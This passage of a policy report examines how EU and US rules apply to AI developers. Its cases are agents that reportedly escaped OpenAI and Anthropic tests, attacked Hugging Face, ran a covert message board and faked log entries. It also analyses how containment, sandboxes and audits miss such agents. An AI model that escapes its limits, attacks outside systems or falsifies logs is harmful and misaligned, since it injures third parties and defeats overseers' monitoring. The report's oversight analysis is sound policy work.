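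Virkkunen's own account suggests a different sequence. She told reporters at the Web Summit in Lisbon that the companies had already answered the earlier, general requests, and that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", which was 6 November. The topics she had listed in Dublin also match the August requests. The Commission therefore most likely sent a general request in late August and a second one, about the incidents, on 6 November. KultureGeek also counts two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November.

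According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture, even though the companies had filed incident reports. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, a problem that a reporting duty can't fix.

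On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Despite earlier headlines about an investigation, the Commission had not opened proceedings by then. Opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

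An open letter from three civil society organisations, which Uuk summarises, urges the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, told AFP that he worried about whether the AI Office had the staff and political support to act quickly. Acting would also be politically difficult, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

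### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Commission may not have the power to punish either company for these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, according to the copy at Mishcon de Reya. These exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

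Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads this literally. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", Bot Mutiny reports. He thinks that legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. Regnier likewise told AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market.

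The comparison has some force. Legislators left laboratories alone so that researchers could work freely, and that freedom does not include breaking into another company's servers. EU courts often consider a law's purpose as well as its words. The Commission also lists loss of control and offensive hacking among the risks that providers of the most capable models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It would be strange if the law did not apply when those risks materialised.

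But the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, and nothing in the quoted wording ends it when a test goes wrong. Courts are also reluctant to let an authority fine a company under a rule the company could not have foreseen. Four members of the European Parliament agree with Scannell. They told AFP that the Act currently does not apply to testing and that this leaves Europeans at the mercy of "dangerous experiments". One of them, Benifei, was a main architect of the Act, which weakens the Commission's case.

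The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Hugging Face attack took place in the real world, but OpenAI thought it was running a closed test. Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company starts using a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. The argument about internal use would help apply the Act to agents already working inside a company, but would help less with those still being tested. The agents left a lot of output on a German wiki, but it is hard to argue that anyone there used it.

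Bloomberg's sources described a more promising theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this theory because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as its release and use. Including development would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The escape would then be evidence of a poor risk assessment, and the Commission would not have to prove that a test had stopped being a test. Companies would reply that Article 55 applies only to models they place on the market, so it can't cover one they never release.

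That reply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling and which powered roughly 35 of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Article 2(8) protects testing only *before* a model reaches the market. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by July, the exemption would not obviously cover those runs. OpenAI could argue that it was testing a different version, with the filters against hacking switched off. Even so, the Commission's strongest case probably concerns these few agents. Its case over the unreleased model, which did far more of the damage, is much weaker.

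The companies could also raise a defence based on timing, because the incidents that Bloomberg describes came to light in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. That defence might fail, since the companies' duties under the Act already applied, but the Commission could avoid the argument by relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected. It could also fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to its November questions, provided it was entitled to ask them.

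Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that the EU could also use its cybersecurity and data protection rules, which don't depend on the AI Act's research exemption. The four members of parliament want legislators to close the gap instead. They also regret that the EU dropped its plan to make AI providers liable for harm.

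## Cybersecurity requirements for developers: the EU Code of Practice and its American counterparts

Security rules for AI developers aim to keep attackers away from model weights and to keep models under test away from other people's systems. The EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws deal mostly with theft of weights. In October 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, three American federal agencies published guidance on containing agents, but no developer has to follow it.

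### Why the rules began with theft

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the source of much of the vocabulary in this field. It considers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, because weights are the product of everything expensive in developing a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs and pay only to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A leak is also irreversible, and at least one leading model had already leaked when the report was published.

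Developers had commercial reasons to prevent theft, and they could draw on decades of ordinary cybersecurity. Containment seemed less urgent until 2026, because agents could do little on their own. Between July and October that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half affected an outside party.

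A defence against the theft of model weights may do nothing to contain an AI agent. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or slow down. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the developer limits data leaving its servers to 100 kilobytes per second. Copying them would take 2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^5 = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 231 days. The same limit would barely hinder an agent attacking another company, because a password or a short command is far smaller than 100 kilobytes.

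### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
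| SL5 | The most capable institutions, when the theft is a top priority |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, fewer people can reach the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. The experts agreed much more about what ordinary criminals can do than about what states can, so the lower levels have firmer support than the upper ones.

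The RAND levels have become a common shorthand, although RAND did not intend them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. METR's example safety framework, based on the third draft of the EU's Code, called for at least SL3 security. The final Code does not set a RAND level and mentions the report only as guidance that developers can compare their protections against. METR (2025) then updated its example to describe protection against defined attackers instead.

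Outsiders also use the levels to guess how secure companies are. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, and noted that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". The estimate is weak evidence, but it shows how little public information there is about these companies' security.

RAND has since applied the approach to the techniques and know-how behind a model, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival who learned those techniques could therefore save years of work without stealing any weights. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it spreads through conversations and documents,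 so the main defence is to limit how much any one person knows. The two highest security levels might require government help, for example with vetting staff. The Code and the state laws focus on models and weights, so they protect this know-how only incidentally.

### What the EU's Code requires

The security rules are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and six vice-chairs drafted. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that its protection is adequate, and Kodama and Chen note that it may face more questions from the AI Office. The security commitment covers a model until its developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

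A signatory must set a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections should stop. The goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. These external attackers already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. Insiders include employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The minimum goal is therefore close to RAND's SL3.

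The developer's security goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", given what the model can do, but the Code doesn't name foreign intelligence agencies. The developer initially judges whether to expect an attack by a state, though it would struggle to argue that no state is interested in the most capable models.

An appendix lists protections for each security objective. To prevent unauthorised copying, for example, a developer must control access to every device that stores weights and set alerts for copying to any other device. It must also keep a register of all copies, encrypt them and check at least every six months who is authorised to use them. Protections against insiders include background checks, staff training, tests of employees' integrity, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

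A developer can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. For instance, a company with staff in a country that restricts background checks could instead require two people to approve any access to the weights. This flexibility is sensible because companies build their systems differently and a fixed list would soon be out of date.

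This part of the Code leaves a gap on containment. The stated objective of the sandboxes is to reduce the risk of a model copying its weights out. A developer could argue that a slow outgoing connection achieves this just as well, even if its agents could use that connection to attack anyone on the internet. Other parts of the Code require signatories to manage the risk of losing control of a model, but they don't list containment measures in the same detail.

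### American state laws set no level

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", as Kodama and Chen quote it. "Unreleased" presumably means unpublished, so the duty would cover a model that customers can use but not download. New York requires the same description. Neither state specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

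A large developer must follow the security practices it describes in its framework, as with the rest of the document, so it has an incentive to describe them vaguely. The security clause covers only model weights, so an agent's attack on another company would have to fall under another part of the framework, such as the part on managing risks from internal use.

### The federal practices of October 2026

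On 16 October NIST, the federal standards institute, issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents, together with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because an executive order required them to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices address "control incidents", in which the AI is the source of the incident, unlike ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target the computer system.

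The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists many of the resulting measures. Each agent should have only the access its task requires, run on infrastructure that the operator discards afterwards, and reach the network only through a monitored gateway that allows approved destinations. Operators should also plant "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent exceeds its limits. Training or testing should start only if senior leaders accept the risk.

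Several of these measures closely match OpenAI's failures. Disposable infrastructure would have made it harder for agents to maintain a message board on a shared service. The agencies advise operators to check that monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, which might have helped when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Hoefer writes that the practices also include keeping tamper-resistant logs, which would help with agents that fake entries.

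The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This helps investigators separate causes, but the damage to the victim is the same. NIST may address such cases elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its general incident guidance, with one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

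TechRadar's contributor criticises the practices for addressing developers but not the organisations that the developers' agents break into. The practices also recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. A security vendor has an interest in finding such gaps, but the omission of accounts and tokens seems to be a real one, given how much the Hugging Face attack relied on other people's credentials.

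### One developer under each set of rules

Suppose 400 employees of Kestrel, the hypothetical developer, can read its model weights directly. No alert goes off when someone copies them, and the company doesn't vet its contractors. Its AI agents have all the permissions of the engineer who starts them. If each of the 400 employees has an independent 0.1% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. With 50 employees, it would be about 5%.

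| Rules | Employees | AI agents | If Kestrel changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Vet staff, restrict access and set alerts, or justify an equivalent | Isolate models so that they can't copy their weights out | A fine of up to 3% of turnover, if the Commission finds a breach of the AI Act |
| California and New York | Describe its security practices and follow them | The same | No penalty if the description is accurate |
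| Federal practices | Little that deals with theft by staff | Restrict each agent's access to what its task requires | No penalty |
| RAND's SL3 | Require several people to approve sensitive access, use copy-resistant software and run an insider threat programme | Allow access to weights only through copy-resistant software | No penalty |

In California and New York, the outcome depends on the wording of Kestrel's own framework. If it allows access to staff "with a business need", Kestrel can claim that all 400 have one. If Kestrel promised a limit of 50, it is breaking the law, and could comply either by cutting access to 50 people or by rewriting the promise.

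The EU's Code requires Kestrel to include insiders in its security goal but doesn't set a maximum number of people. Kestrel could still argue that it needs all 400, though it would have to defend that to the AI Office. The federal practices would stop its agents from inheriting their engineers' permissions but would do little about a dishonest engineer. Kestrel would need measures from more than one set of rules to fix both problems.

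### Secrecy and verification

A regulator can enforce security rules only if it knows how a company protects itself, and the company has good reason to keep that secret. A thief could use a published account of Kestrel's alerts and access lists to choose whom to bribe. But RAND also warns against leaving security entirely to companies, because one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could affect people far outside the company.

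Under the Code, signatories file their safety documents confidentially with the AI Office. A signatory submits its full safety framework within five business days of approving it, and normally its full Model Report by the time it releases the model. It publishes summaries, without the sensitive details, only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can thus compare companies and question weak plans. It began doing so in August, when it asked developers how they protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks.

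The AI Office will hold descriptions of several companies' defences in one place, which makes it an attractive target. The Code also lets a company redact its Model Report where national security law requires it, so American law could prevent a developer from sharing the details that matter most. A written description can't prove that a defence works. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews only if a company's own expertise is "inadequate", and the company is the first to judge that.

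A government could instead send inspectors with security clearances to examine systems on the company's premises. They could see logs and test alerts without taking sensitive documents away, and publish only their verdict. But few people have the necessary skills, and developers can pay them more than a government can. An inspector with deep access is also another potential insider threat. European inspectors may not hold American clearances. If the NSA provided the inspectors, foreign customers might distrust them because the agency also breaks into computer systems. The public would have to accept a verdict it couldn't check. Private auditors would face many of the same problems, and how much they could verify would depend on their access.

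Testing a company's defences reveals less about how they work, because an authority could publish the result without publishing the method. The Code's definition of an outside attacker is specific enough to serve as a test, in which ten experienced professionals would be hired and given several months and €1 million to try to reach the weights. RAND's SL3 already includes attacks by an elite outside team that can study the system's design and code, as well as tests of the defences against insiders.

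A pass would be weak evidence of good security. If such a team would succeed 30% of the time, a company would still pass one test 70% of the time and three independent tests in a row 34% of the time. A failure would be much more informative, but announcing it before the company had fixed the weakness would invite a real attack. The authority would therefore need the result immediately, but it would have to be kept from the public until the weakness was fixed.

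## Illinois's annual audits and California's rules for auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire a private auditor every year to check whether they keep their safety promises. California does not require audits, but two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit an AI company.

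Legislators in California and New York had removed audit requirements from earlier bills. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Illinois kept its requirement despite strong technology industry opposition. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress said the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

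### Who needs an audit, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's thresholds and applies its audit requirement only to large frontier developers. Its definition of a critical safety incident also matches California's, but its 72-hour reporting deadline matches New York's.

Law firms disagree about when the Act takes effect. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) give 1 January 2027. The text supports the earlier date. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, and the Act sets no later start date for the incident reporting duty. The safety framework and the audit become compulsory on 1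 January 2028, the date Cooley gives.

A company that becomes large after that gets 90 days before the audit duty begins. If Birchwood, the opening section's imaginary company with a big model and small sales, became large on 1 January 2028, it would need a published framework that day, and its audit duty would begin on 31 March. The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no date for finishing the work, so the public might not see some of the first reports until 2029.

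### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the transparency report for each new model, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act refers to compliance with "this Section", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also read the audit as limited to Section 10. Levi and colleagues and Cooley instead describe the audit as covering the whole Act.

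The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so if an auditor found that a company had hidden a reportable incident, the Act would require the audit report to mention it only if hiding it also broke Section 10. Hiding an incident might well break Section 10, since every framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

That requirement could also let auditors examine questions that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. If a framework like OpenAI's committed the company to a procedure for handling alerts about escaping agents, an auditor could check whether the on-call staff followed it on a night like 27 June. Without such a commitment, the auditor would have nothing to compare the staff's decision with.

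The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without copying them or taking notes. These rules protect secrets, but a complete ban on notes would make it hard to compare hundreds of records. The Act also doesn't expressly let the auditor interview engineers, run a model or draw its own sample of records, as METR did at OpenAI.

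The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

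The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must give its reasons as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given that state's Attorney General access to full reports on request. Illinois officials might still obtain a full copy in a lawsuit. Legislators seem to have expected this to happen sometimes, because they exempted unredacted reports held by the state from public records law.

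A bad audit finding does not by itself lead to a penalty. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to have the audit done, and the auditor's report would be useful evidence in such a case. But the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations or stop using a model while it fixes a problem. The Act's penalties apply only to large developers, so a careless auditor would face none.

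### How a weak framework passes

Illinois requires auditors to check whether a company follows its framework, but not to judge whether the framework would keep anyone safe.

Suppose the two imaginary companies from the opening section, Aldine and the larger Kestrel, each run 400 tests in a year of their models' hacking skills with the safety filters off. Aldine promises to take whatever precautions it considers appropriate during these tests. Kestrel promises to cut them off from the internet and to have two engineers approve each one in writing.

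| | Aldine | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Precautions that Aldine considers appropriate | No internet access, and written approval from two engineers |
| Practice | Internet access in all 400 tests, each with one engineer's approval | No internet access in any test, but one approval missing in 12 |
| Audit finding | Aldine followed its framework | Kestrel broke its framework in 3% of tests |

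Aldine's agents could attack a stranger's servers as OpenAI's did, but its audit report would be clean because Aldine considered its precautions appropriate. Kestrel's tests are far safer, yet its report could record 12 deviations. Even if the auditor decided that these were immaterial and that Kestrel had substantially complied, Kestrel's report would be no better than Aldine's and might look worse.

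Kestrel could improve next year's audit result by training its staff or by committing to less in its framework. The Act lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Act requires a framework to address ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the measures for reducing risk, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection for any of them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that several developers already make commitments too vague to audit. It cites "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can satisfy without consulting anyone.

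There is still a good case for starting with compliance. Safety benchmarks remain contested, so an auditor who judged adequacy today would rely heavily on personal opinion. A compliance audit also makes a specific framework more useful to outsiders. Once they know that Kestrel does what it promises in 97% of tests, they can argue about whether the promise is good enough. The audit adds much less to a framework like Aldine's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which defends the Illinois law, wants other states to go further and set substantive standards for frameworks.

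### California's registry

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must disclose the standards it uses, the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, and the California laws under which it conducts audits. The law doesn't require the agency to test applicants' skills, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

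California's independence rules for auditors are more detailed than those in Illinois, where neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

| | Illinois | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year, if it is large | No |
| Can auditors review work they did for the developer? | The Act has no specific rule | No |
| Can a developer's former employee audit it? | The Act has no specific rule | Not for 12 months, if the person had a material role in the work under audit |
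| Can an auditor take a job with the developer? | The Act has no specific rule | Not while taking part in the audit |
| Who must receive the report? | The developer; the public and the state get a redacted copy | The developer |
| What happens to a bad auditor? | The Act sets no penalty | Possible removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |

The waiting period in the final version of AB 1405 applies only to people who move from a developer to an auditor. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a developer within 12 months of completing an audit of it. Without that bar, an auditor could apply for a job with a developer days after signing a favourable report on it.

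Accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, California's accountancy board investigates. This gives a new industry an experienced supervisor, although the board's experience is in accounting rather than the behaviour of AI agents.

Each registered auditor must describe the limitations of its audit, including matters within the agreed scope that it didn't assess and material gaps in its access. A reader could then distinguish a thorough check from one where the company had withheld the logs. But the auditor doesn't have to list what the parties left out of the scope. An auditor working on the terms that OpenAI gave METR could therefore comply without drawing attention to OpenAI's decisions in May. The law also doesn't require the company to publish the report.

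### State-recognised verifiers and the legal benefit of an audit

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing the metrics and methods for those assessments. Such assessments come closer to judging safety than a compliance check does, but the law doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

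An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One set was for judging whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the other for judging whether it substantially exceeded them. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency develops criteria for the verifiers after considering existing standards. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, but their employers would benefit from standards they already meet.

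The agency must consider an auditor's technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and freedom from the developer's control when deciding whether the auditor qualifies. Auditors can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity when it sets rules for suspending or removing auditors. The cybersecurity provision is sensible, since a testing partner's mistake reportedly played a role in Anthropic's three intrusions.

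SB 813 gives companies a modest legal reason to choose an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq (2026) calls the meaning of this unclear and suggests that courts might treat the audit as a mitigating factor. This protection is much weaker than a safe harbour, because a court could give the audit little weight.

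Cooley warns that audit findings may also become evidence against the company in investigations and lawsuits. In the opening section's example, Kestrel's auditor found that a promised barrier existed on only two of the company's five computing clusters. If Kestrel ignored the finding and an agent then escaped from one of the other three, a victim could use the report to show that the company had known about the gap. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives Kestrel a reason to fix the problem, but it also discourages companies from commissioning audits that the law doesn't require.

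This question became a practical one in November, when California's Attorney General sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI could not have obtained an audit from a state-designated verifier before those attacks, because the agency had not begun designating verifiers.

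### The governor's earlier deadlines

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September, nine days after the two laws, telling the agency to work faster.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | No change |

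Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the registry. December is more likely, since Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives May for the verifiers' criteria and December for key work on the registry. Although a governor can speed up an agency's work, he can't change the date of the ban, which is set by statute. Auditors should therefore have about 13 months when registration is optional.

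If the agency keeps to the new timetable, the registry will open a month before Illinois's audit duty begins. Large developers in Illinois could consult California's list of auditors and their methods. It is less clear whether someone who audits a San Francisco company for Illinois will have to register in California from 2029. The company's framework would serve both states' laws, but AB 1405 also contains a provision against impeding audits that certain earlier statutes require.

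The order also asked experts whether frontier developers should have to submit their frameworks and risk assessments to outside verification. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes a proposal to verify these documents under standards that a verification organisation considers adequate. This would stop Aldine from setting its own standards, but would let a private verifier, possibly one that Aldine pays, choose them. The panel's November recommendations, which need legislation, would have the state set the standards instead. Random Lengths News reports that companies would also need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

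### When the audited company pays

In both states, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A ban on paying for favourable results removes the crudest conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters.

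Suppose an auditor earns $600,000 a year in profit from Kestrel and hopes to keep the contract for another nine years, for a total of $5.4 million. If it believes that reporting a serious failure would raise its chance of losing the contract by 35 percentage points, reporting has an expected cost of 0.35 × $5.4 million, or about $1.9 million. Illinois sets no penalty for hiding the failure, so the auditor has only the risks of a lawsuit and a damaged reputation to weigh against that cost.

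However, an auditor with four clients like Kestrel would lose $21.6 million if it were removed from California's registry and lost them all. Such an auditor would expect to lose money by hiding the failure if the chance of detection were above about 9%. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate after a complaint and protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, but it doesn't provide for routine checks of auditors' work.

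A field experiment on factory pollution offers some of the best evidence on this conflict. The Indian state of Gujarat required many plants to have environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of another system on 473 plants, run with the state's regulator. Half the plants, chosen at random, switched to the new system, and the rest kept the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

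Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, mostly soot and dust. The technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

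### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI auditors too, since they have the same reason to please a paying client. California's panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, CalMatters reported. If the state assigned auditors, developers could not reward a lenient one with another contract. The recommendation covers only part of the Gujarat system, which also included central payment and repeat measurements.

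Random assignment works best when there are many auditors and many companies. If three qualified auditors served eight developers, each would audit a given developer about once every three years, and relationships could still form. The state would also have to rule out some assignments because the auditor had recently worked for the developer. It could still choose the auditor, but the choice would be less random.

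The repeat measurements are harder to copy. A technician can take a second reading from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company's internal controls are adequate. Repeat checks would work better for specific promises such as Kestrel's. If an auditor concealed the 12 missing approvals among Kestrel's 400 tests, a second auditor who rechecked 20 tests at random would have a 46% chance of finding at least one, and rechecking 60 would give an 86% chance. These figures assume that the approval records are genuine, which is less certain when agents can alter logs.

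The effect on pollution may carry over least. Gujarat had a limit on emissions and a regulator that could punish plants for exceeding it. Illinois allows a weak framework, so an honest report showing that Aldine had followed one would give the company little reason to change. The experiment tested its reforms together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

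### Levels of assurance and evaluators inside the companies

Audits also differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should withstand attempts at deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

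Such a scale would help readers of Illinois's reports, because audits under the same law could differ greatly in depth. An auditor who read selected documents for a week and one who tested live systems for three months might both find substantial compliance. The Act requires a description of the method, but few customers would know how to interpret it. Auditors can also be deceived even if the company is honest, because agents can fake log entries, as some did at OpenAI.

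Timing is another weakness of an annual audit. OpenAI's first message board lasted from 12 May to 5 July. An auditor who made a single two-week visit, starting on a random day of the year, would have had about a 19% chance of being there while it ran. A later auditor could still have found traces in the logs, but too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such problems sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Newsom signed his order less than a week after Amodei called for AI development to slow, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. In the order, he asked experts to study whether the state should require frontier developers to host a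 verification organisation on site.

Neither pledge gives an evaluator a legal right to enter, stay or publish. The order did not create one either, since it only commissioned advice, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). CalMatters' account of the November recommendations includes mandatory independent testing and the licensing of auditors, but no requirement for permanent on-site evaluators. The value of the pledges therefore still depends on whether the companies honour them and what each company lets its evaluators see and say.

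An embedded evaluator who saw the message board would need direct access to people who could stop the tests, and preferably the right to warn a public authority if those people refused. Being present would not be enough, since a team at OpenAI saw the board in May and the tests still went on. Permanent evaluators might also grow close to the staff they work with, so their employer or the state should rotate them.

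### Cost, scarce expertise and false comfort

Audits are most burdensome for companies just above the revenue threshold. A thorough audit costing $5 million would take 0.8% of Aldine's $620 million in revenue but only 0.025% of Kestrel's $20 billion. California's panel proposed a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, which would fund a public computing service but make audits more expensive. Companies could save money by using one audit for several purposes. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements where practicable. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own if that regime also requires equivalent audits.

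A $5 million audit would cost more than the maximum penalty for not having one, which is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A large developer would probably still pay for the audit, because openly refusing would damage its reputation and invite further investigation. But it could save much of the money by commissioning a shallow audit, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than a refusal.

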